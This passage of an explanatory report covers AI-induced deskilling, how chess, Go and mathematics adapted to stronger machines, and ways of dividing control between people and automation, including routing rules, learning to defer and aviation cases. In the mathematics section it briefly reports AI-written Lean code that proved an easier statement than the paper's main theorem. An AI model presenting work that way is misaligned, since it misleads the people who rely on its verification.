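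Using AI can also improve how well people perform without it. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, those given an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, a small to moderate gain, and kept most of that advantage a week later. The gains were largest among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while people who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Fan concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding skills across the population. The large datasets cover only what people do with AI, so they don't show how well people can work without it, and the trials are small and short.

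### The accountants who lost their software

People may not notice that they have lost a skill as long as the machine keeps working. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish firm whose accountants had used specialised software for about a decade. The software, which was not AI, calculated how much value assets such as equipment had lost, and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general accounting system that left most of this work to people.

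One accountant found that she had forgotten how to do the work without the software. Another had only ever worked with it and had never learned, so the change of system exposed both deskilling and never-skilling. The accountants could not say which features the new system needed, because they did not know everything the old one had done. The firm left out what someone had called a "luxury feature", but that feature had made a necessary adjustment to the accounts. Nobody made the adjustments for two years, and the accountants found out only when the balance sheets did not match.

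The accountants recovered by studying the regulations, copying the old software's reports into spreadsheets to work out its logic, writing manuals together and taking courses. For the hardest cases, they paid the old software's supplier for advice. Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems, and the missing feature would have caused trouble however much the accountants remembered. Still, the case shows how a firm can overlook a loss of skill for years. The old software included explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely read them because the results were reliably right.

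### Manual flying

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various automated systems switched off. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

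The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with safety alerts about manual flying in 2013 and 2017, and with fuller guidance, *Flightpath Management*, in 2022. The guidance encourages airlines to have pilots fly by hand regularly, at least sometimes for whole departures and arrivals, and with different combinations of automated systems switched off. Casner's results suggest that switching off only the autopilot exercises the skill pilots keep best, while switching off the navigation aids as well would exercise the skills they tend to lose.

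### Does the loss matter?

Losing a skill may do no harm if a better tool is always available. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of handwriting after typing arrived and changing gears by hand after automatic cars arrived. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning a useful one. Some surgeons take this view of open operations that keyhole surgery has largely replaced. Patients usually recover faster from keyhole surgery, and few would agree to a larger wound to give their surgeon practice. But surgeons sometimes have to switch to open surgery when a keyhole operation runs into trouble, and these are often difficult cases.

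How often people have to work without the tool therefore makes a great difference. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose this is right, and that getting used to AI lowers detection without it by 6 points. Introducing AI then raises the overall detection rate only if:

8.1 × share of examinations with AI > 6 × share of examinations without AI

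To perform better overall than they did before AI, doctors must use it in more than about 43% of examinations. But if the doctors in those trials had already become 6 points worse at working without AI, the gain over their original performance is only 2.1 points, and the threshold rises to about 74%. If the AI is always available, the lost skill does not reduce performance on this measure.

Even when an AI tool is always available, someone may have to catch its errors. The engineers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind in finding errors, the skill they would most need for checking AI-written code. However, keeping a skill does not guarantee that people can supervise a much better system. Shi and colleagues' raters missed most of Sonnet's errors even when they worked without its help. As AI improves, checking its work becomes a weaker reason to preserve a skill. Preparing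 for outages remains a good reason, because even a more accurate AI cannot help when the hospital's network is down.

A profession also has to train successors. One doctor can lose a skill without much harm if her colleagues still have it, but if a whole generation never learns it, there may be nobody left to teach it. The accountants could turn to their old supplier, whose staff still understood the calculations. Their manager was frustrated by the change but valued the knowledge his own staff had regained. He still expected more automation, because accounting's profit margins were too thin to pay for so much manual work. Firms under this pressure may let a skill disappear even when the profession would be better off keeping it.

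### Countermeasures

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, said there was "no established solution against deskilling right now" (Lenharo, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026). The simplest proposal is regular sessions without AI. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She warned that simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so operators also need to practise general problem-solving strategies.

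The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that unaided sessions are enough. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more practice than most proposals would provide. If the AI did cause the fall in detection, that much practice did not prevent it. Unaided sessions might preserve the underlying skill without restoring the doctors' attention. They are still useful as a test, because they can reveal a loss before the AI breaks down.

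Another proposal is for people to answer before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduced over-reliance, but they measured people's decisions with the AI, not their skill without it. The evidence on learning is less direct but encouraging. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues that Fan describes, 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and gave advice. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect. Go players, who can compare their own moves with an AI's after a game, have also improved.

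Learners can be given too little help, though. Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. The odds of revising their work were about three times as high for students who were told what to change as for those who were only prompted to reflect on it. Beginners may need some direct help before they can learn from their own attempts.

Protected training, in which trainees work without AI until they are competent, is the most obvious defence against never-skilling. Bastani and colleagues' results support keeping beginners away from an AI that gives them solutions. But in the same study, students whose AI tutor gave hints did about as well on the exam as students without AI, and Contractor and Reyes's participants learned more with AI than without it. Banning AI during training can also harm the people trainees serve. The less experienced Norwegian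 doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI, up from 31.9% before, so some of their patients would have been worse off without it. A training hospital could instead let trainees examine the patient first and then switch on the AI to show what they missed. This would give trainees practice without depriving patients of the AI's help.

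## How have chess, Go and mathematics adapted to machines that do better?

Chess players have lived with stronger machines for about twenty years, Go players for about ten, and mathematicians for only months. People in all three fields have largely stopped arguing about whether the machines are better and have had to decide how to respond.

### Human-computer chess teams

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Nine years later, a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat another world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and no major match of this kind has taken place since.

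Kasparov responded to his defeat by promoting "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game and then chooses the move. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he recalled trying it in 1998 against Veselin Topalov. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with engines on both sides they drew 3–3. His usual advantage in calculation disappeared because both players could leave calculation to an engine.

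Freestyle tournaments went further by admitting any combination of people and computers. In June 2005, two amateurs with three computers won one of them, beating teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). The Elo rating system gives an idea of how badly they would have done without the computers. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half:

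expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(opponent's lead in rating / 400))

The stronger of the two, Steven Cramton, was rated 1,685, while a player must reach 2,500 to become a grandmaster. Playing alone, he could expect to score about 1% of the points against an opponent rated 2,500. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers had mattered more than strength at chess. Computing power alone was not enough either. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reported that two versions of the supercomputer Hydra failed to get past the main stage, and that only the one with some human help had any chance.

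The human members of these teams seldom added much chess judgement of their own. They mostly decided which engine to follow when engines disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). This helps only while a person can tell which engine is more likely to be wrong. Engines soon competed well without people, and five entries with no human help qualified from another freestyle tournament, which ChessBase covered in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. Marginal Revolution reported that by 2024 engines had for years been too strong for human choices to help. Choosing between engines had since become worthwhile again because some were built on different principles, but a program now made the choice.

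The human contribution probably became negligible between 2008 and the early 2020s, but it is hard to date the change more exactly. The main freestyle series ended in 2008, so teams and engines had fewer chances to meet, and comparing old games is difficult. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* describes an attempt that used the engine Rybka to judge the moves, although many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka to choose them.

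Chess is still mainly a contest between people. Players may not consult engines during ordinary tournament games, and engines have separate championships. The chess world watched Magnus Carlsen win the human title in London while stronger engines were playing one another online, according to The New Atlantis. Between games, players use engines to prepare and train, mostly by having them evaluate a particular position or move, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Some elite events, including a 2025 tour that Carlsen won, shuffle the pieces' starting positions, which makes openings prepared with an engine much less useful.

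### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one. Lee said afterwards that the program had made him realise he "must study Go more". When he retired in November 2019, he told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

Most Go professionals kept playing after programs surpassed them, and their play improved. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo, a program stronger than any human, estimated the player's chances of winning after each move and after the move it would have chosen instead. By this measure, professional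 play improved little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then improved substantially after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

Players also left familiar paths sooner. The researchers marked the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their records, and after AlphaGo that move tended to come earlier. The next table shows the average quality of new and familiar moves on the researchers' index, measured from the level of familiar moves before AlphaGo and adjusted for the player and the stage of the game:

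| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before machines surpassed human players, new moves were on average much worse than familiar ones. Afterwards they were only slightly worse. Since they were still no better than familiar moves, novelty alone does not explain why play improved.

Memorising the AI's moves is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement when they left out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position neither player has seen before. Players could still have learned general patterns from the AI, or its second-best moves. The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so something else may have contributed, but it would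 have to explain why progress sped up just then, after decades of slow improvement.

Go professionals have a stronger reason to learn from AI than many people who use it at work. They must play tournament games without it, so they can use its answers only if they remember and understand them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to teach such lessons deliberately. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the line of play it chose with lines it rejected, and searched for a list of weights, v, that satisfied:

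v · z (chosen line) ≥ v · z (rejected line)

The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The researchers looked for lists of weights with as few non-zero entries as possible and treated each one as a candidate concept, meaning something that AlphaZero's preferred plans tend to increase. To see whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version's moves improved in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because human games might already contain them.

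Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Overall, they found AlphaZero's move in 25% of the puzzles before seeing its lines and about 46% afterward. Individual gains ranged from 6 to 42 percentage points.

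In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence around the opponent's king, so White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

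Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. There was no control group, and the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (the likely size of chance variation in that average) of 0.12. This error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles and this pattern of changes implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that after the lesson the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but played a different one.

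### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians had much less time to adjust. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. It estimates very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

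OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. All three depended on a sign error, and none came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. About 45% of all the manuscripts had Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

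### Why people can accept a proof they could not have found

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct without knowing how someone found it. In a formal proof, each step must follow from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules, so a fairly small program can check them all. A mathematician can therefore accept a theorem that an AI has formally proved without treating the AI as an epistemic authority. The AI's track record doesn't matter, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its source.

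Mathematicians wanted this certainty for their own work first. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, recalls that Thomas Hales wanted to convince the world of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, while Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself of one of his own results. But translating a proof into code was very slow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) takes an old rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and guesses that a research page needs 20 times as much. OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, would then have taken:

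166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours of human work

OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Mathematicians can now use AI to check their own papers too, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how.

A checker confirms that the code proves a statement, but people still need to know that it is the right statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks correct but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that version could pass the checker, but an AI could prove a statement that is true and easier than the intended one. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it would.

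The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, shows how a result gains acceptance when these checks go well. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, released a proof 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved that statement.

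Several programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then checked the proof itself. One took less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Using several checkers was a sensible precaution, because Lean had contained a bug that could have let a false proof through. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

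Some statements are much harder to vet. An AI system from the company Axiom used about 5,600 lines of essential definitions to state the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions, and he thought the system's proof was the best evidence that the statement was right.

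### What is left for mathematicians

Few mathematicians think that collecting correct theorems is their whole job. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". Many contributors to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) take a similar view. One of them, Nicholas Williams, wrote that human understanding must remain the goal and that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are worth making, but he was sad that solving problems would no longer set mathematicians apart. These were the first responses of people who chose to write in, so they do not show how common each view is.

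Understanding may matter for its own sake or because it leads to further discoveries, and the second reason is more vulnerable to AI. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as writing that mathematicians had been "dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". In a later post, *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson argued that people who understood the new proofs could find more uses for the ideas in them, but conceded that people could also leave this work to AI. If they did, they would need some other reason to spend years understanding the proofs, such as enjoying it.

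Training is a more immediate problem. Henry Bradford worried in Proofs and Prompts that bright young people might no longer have enough incentive to spend years learning the craft. Henry Wilton added that open problems had given the field long-term goals and a measure of progress, and that OpenAI had used up many of them at once. Formal checking can also create work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

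### Playing and checking

Chess and Go survived as human activities because people enjoy playing them and watching others play. When a grandmaster chooses a worse move than an engine would, only the grandmaster suffers, but when a doctor chooses a worse treatment, the patient may suffer for years and is unlikely to be consoled by knowing that a human chose it. People may enjoy mathematics as they enjoy chess, but universities and governments also pay for it because they want results.

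Most practical decisions are harder to check than a proof. A company that follows an AI's advice on where to build a factory will see how that site performs, but not how the others would have done. It has to rely mainly on the AI's record, as chess players do when they trust an engine's evaluation of a position. Engines, however, earn their records over thousands of games with clear results.

Some decisions can be only partly checked by a program. A school can use a simple one to confirm that an AI's timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, even if nobody knows how the AI produced it. But the program will not check whether a teacher has time to collect her child from nursery unless someone has listed that as a requirement. Like the mathematicians writing their statements, the school has to specify its requirements correctly, but it has no library of requirements that experts have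 already vetted.

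## How can control be divided between a person and a machine?

When people cannot fully check a machine's decisions, they can still choose how much of the work to give it, who may stop it, and whether the person's or the machine's decision prevails when the two differ. Engineers began to classify these arrangements in the 1970s, in work on remote-controlled underwater vehicles.

### Levels of automation

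An operator on a ship cannot steer such a vehicle precisely by hand if the signals take seconds to arrive, so a computer has to do some of the work. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten ways of sharing it. Later researchers shortened their wording to roughly this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
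| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

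The most important step on the scale is from level 5 to level 6, because it changes what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose a computer recommends releasing water from a reservoir before a storm, and the engineer on duty doesn't respond because she is busy with a call. The gates stay shut at level 5 and open at level 6.

A single level of automation cannot describe a job in which a computer does some parts and a person does others. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set a separate level for each. At the reservoir, sensors might measure the rain and a program might forecast the flood without human help. The engineer would then decide whether to open the gates, and motors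 would open them on her order. Another reservoir might also be partly automated, but with people reading the gauges and a computer deciding whether to open the gates and flood the fields downstream.

Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to ask first how each choice would affect people's workload, alertness, awareness of the situation and skill, and then how reliable the machine was and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. They were more cautious about automating risky decisions than about automating the gathering and analysis of information behind them. Linda Onnasch and colleagues found some support for this when they pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but left people worse at coping when it failed. This harm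 was most likely when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

### In, on and over the loop

Most current writing about AI uses a simpler scheme. A person is in the loop if they approve each decision, on the loop if they monitor the system and can intervene, and over the loop if they set its goals and review its overall results.

The number of decisions often determines which of these is possible. Suppose a bank's AI decides whether to release or block 20,000 payments a day, and a person needs one minute to check each. Keeping a person in the loop for every payment would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. One person on the loop could watch a screen of recent decisions, but as Bainbridge pointed out, people cannot watch for rare events for long. A manager over the loop could set the rules and read a weekly report, but would learn of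 a theft only after the thief had spent the money.

The bank can put a person in the loop for some payments and leave the rest to the AI, but then it needs a rule for choosing which ones a person sees.

### A routing rule

Such a rule can compare the expected cost of each choice. Let p be the AI's confidence that its decision is right, h the chance that a person would get the case wrong, k the cost of a person's review and C the cost of an error. If the AI's confidence is accurate, then:

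expected cost of leaving the case to the AI = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of sending it to a person = k + h × C

The bank should send the case to a person when the first cost is higher than the second:

(1 − p) × C > k + h × C

Dividing by C and rearranging gives the rule:

send the case to a person when p < 1 − h − k/C

Suppose people err on 10% of payments, a review costs €20 and an error costs €1,000. A review is then worthwhile when the AI's confidence is below 1 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.88. If the AI is 80% confident about a payment, leaving the decision to it costs €200 on average, while a review costs €20 plus an expected €100 for the reviewer's errors. Sending the payment to a person therefore saves the bank €80 on average.

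That calculation uses people's error rate on all payments, but the payments the AI is least confident about are often hard for people too. If people err on 25% of these hard cases, the threshold for them falls to 0.73. Reviewing the same payment then has an expected cost of €270, so the bank loses €70 by asking for a review. A bank that relied on its staff's error rate on ordinary payments would make this mistake on every hard case where the AI's confidence is between 0.73 and 0.88.

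The stakes have a limited effect on the threshold. With a 10% human error rate and a €20 review, it is 0.70 when an error costs €100 and just under 0.90 when an error costs €100,000. It never exceeds 0.90, because replacing an AI that is right 95% of the time with a person who is right 90% of the time makes an error more likely, however much is at stake. People who want a human decision in the most serious cases therefore need a further reason, such as distrust of the AI's stated confidence or the need for someone to answer for the result.

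The rule also assumes that all errors cost the same and that the bank can hire as many reviewers as it needs. If releasing a fraudulent payment costs more than blocking an honest one, the bank has to compare the expected cost of each type of error. If reviewers are scarce, it should give them the cases where a review saves most. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies the related problem of how to divide a fixed budget of human answers among survey questions that an AI is also answering. On a real survey of 68 questions, concentrating human answers where they corrected the AI most achieved the same accuracy as an even split, with up to 4.5% fewer human answers. The saving was modest, but it grew when the researchers made the questions differ more in importance and cost.

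### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have tried to learn the rule from data instead of calculating it from assumed error rates. In the older approach, which goes back to C. K. Chow, a program declines to answer when its confidence falls below a fixed level. This treats people as equally good at all the cases the program hands to them.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which the program takes account of the person's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own. In the paper's example, a program that detects skin cancer is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the program's confidence would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased program should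 pass the doctor fewer of that group's cases. The method improved accuracy and fairness in experiments with simulated decision-makers, whose faults were probably more regular than those of real people.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that if reviews are free, the best possible rule is for the program to defer whenever its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. This is the bank's rule with k set to zero. Their method can also include a cost for each review.

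Researchers can train a program to follow the rule by adding "defer" to its list of possible answers. Each training example contains the case, the right answer and what the expert said. Training always rewards the right answer, and also rewards deferring when the expert was right. The program thus learns to defer on the kinds of case that are difficult for it but that the expert gets right.

Training the two parts together can also change what the program becomes good at. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple program and two groups of cases, of which the expert handles the larger perfectly. Trained alone, the program has to fit both groups and does badly on each, but if it is trained with the expert in mind, it can leave the larger group to the expert and concentrate on the smaller one. But finding the best division is hard. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) showed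 that earlier methods could miss a division with no errors. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even for very simple programs, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They offered an exact method for medium-sized problems and a faster approximate one for larger ones.

All these rules depend on calibration. If the bank's AI assigns 90% confidence to payments that it gets right only 80% of the time, the routing rule leaves them with the AI at an expected cost of €200 each, when a review would have cost €120. Learning to defer can correct such errors if they appear in the training data, but the program's estimate of when to defer must be calibrated too. Routing gained so little in Shi and colleagues' tests partly because the confidence scores were poorly separated.

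The human error rate can also go out of date as staff leave, tire or lose practice. Once the system is running, people see only the cases it sends them, so nobody learns how they would do on the rest. The bank could also send people a small random sample of the other payments. At first these reviews would cost more than they saved, but they would show whether the rule still fitted the staff and the AI.

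### The Überlingen collision

Some decisions leave no time to route a case or discuss it. When two aircraft are on course to collide, the pilots may have less than a minute, so they need to know in advance whose instruction to follow.

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

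A Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They were already descending when they received an instruction to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and they kept descending without telling the controller about it, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports. The 757's crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The controller repeated his order, and the aircraft collided at 35,400 feet about half a minute after the Tupolev's crew acknowledged it, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008).

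The written rules had not settled whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two disagreed. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* describes a manual that forbade manoeuvres against TCAS in one place and contradicted this in another. The TCAS guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, and the investigators noted that pilots could reasonably take this to mean that the controller had priority. They recommended giving TCAS priority. Under international rules, pilots must now follow its advisories even against a controller's instruction. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, allows exceptions only for dangers as serious as hitting the ground.

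This rule makes sense even if TCAS does not judge better than controllers in general. It has fresher information about the two aircraft in the last seconds, and it coordinates two crews who cannot consult each other. The aircraft move apart if both crews follow TCAS, but they may move the same way if one crew instead follows a controller who does not know the TCAS instructions, as happened at Überlingen. Letting each crew use its own judgement would remove this coordination, which is the main benefit, even if every crew were usually right.

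The case also shows a limit of the ten-level scale, which describes who carries out each step but not who has the authority to decide. That authority depends on the organisation's rules. TCAS is at about level 4, because it suggests a manoeuvre that the pilots usually fly themselves. Yet the pilots must follow the suggestion, so TCAS has more authority than some systems that act on their own.

People need training to follow even a clear rule. In a later near-collision, the crews of an Airbus A319 and a business jet both began to follow TCAS. A controller then told the business jet to descend, and its pilots stopped climbing and descended, although TCAS had been issuing a climb instruction for 14 seconds, according to FlightGlobal.

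### When the machine takes the controls

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn and then cannot respond to instructions. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with a system that takes control to prevent a crash. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the ground. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and hands back control. In 2016 a trainee blacked out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his aircraft out of its dive while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover.

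The designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until a competent pilot would almost certainly have acted, and the pilot can still override it. In terms of the routing rule, it takes over when the person's chance of error is close to 1.

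Few decisions suit this arrangement so well, because the danger is easy to measure, the remedy is nearly always the same, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little harm. A system that took over a company's finances whenever it predicted bankruptcy would have none of these advantages.

### Sudden handover

Control can also pass from the machine to the person, often when the task is hardest. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when ice crystals blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed. The autopilot switched off, and so did some of the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable instruments.

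Holding the aircraft's usual pitch and engine power would have kept it close to level flight. Instead, one pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The stall warning made it harder to recognise because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and restarted when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off.

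The accident had several causes, including the sensors and the crew's training, so it cannot be blamed on automation alone. But the autopilot disconnected just when the instruments had become hard to interpret, and understanding instrument failures was one of the mental skills that the airline pilots Casner studied had trouble with. A better handover would have shown the crew what had failed and what the aircraft would do if they left the controls alone.

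Partly automated cars pose the same problem for people with far less training. Some cars steer and brake but require the driver to watch the road constantly. Others let the driver look away in certain conditions, then ask them to take over when those conditions end. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Bo Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, though averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or tablet and faster when the situation was more urgent.

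Automated cars should not be designed around the average time drivers need to take over, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator, without any emergency, for *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 57 metres in the shortest of those times and 771 metres in the longest.

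Drivers can also put their hands on the wheel faster than they can work out what is happening on the road. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers took about 40 seconds to steer stably after resuming control. An urgent alarm may therefore make a driver react quickly before they know where the other cars are.

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires a car to give the driver at least ten seconds in most planned handovers. If the driver does not respond, the car must slow down and stop. The second requirement matters more than the first, since some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed longer than ten seconds. This can make a car fairly safe, but an airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its crew must be ready to fly it.

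### Meaningful human control

Control is harder to divide with weapons than with aircraft or cars, because weapons are meant to kill some people and spare others. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 popularised the demand for "meaningful human control" over such weapons. Many governments and organisations have since used the phrase but disagree about what it means.

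Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

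Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley during the next hour. If a tank's crew climb out with their hands up, he has a strong reason to spare them. If the drone cannot recognise surrender and attacks them, it fails the tracking condition, even though he ordered the mission. Suppose also that he did not know about this limit, and that the engineers who did assumed no one would use the drone near surrendering troops. Then the tracing condition may fail as well, because nobody both understood the risk and saw themselves as responsible for it.

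On this account, a person does not have to approve every shot. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could meet both conditions if it responded only to objects with the speed and path of a missile, and if the captain who switched it on knew its limits and had checked for other aircraft.

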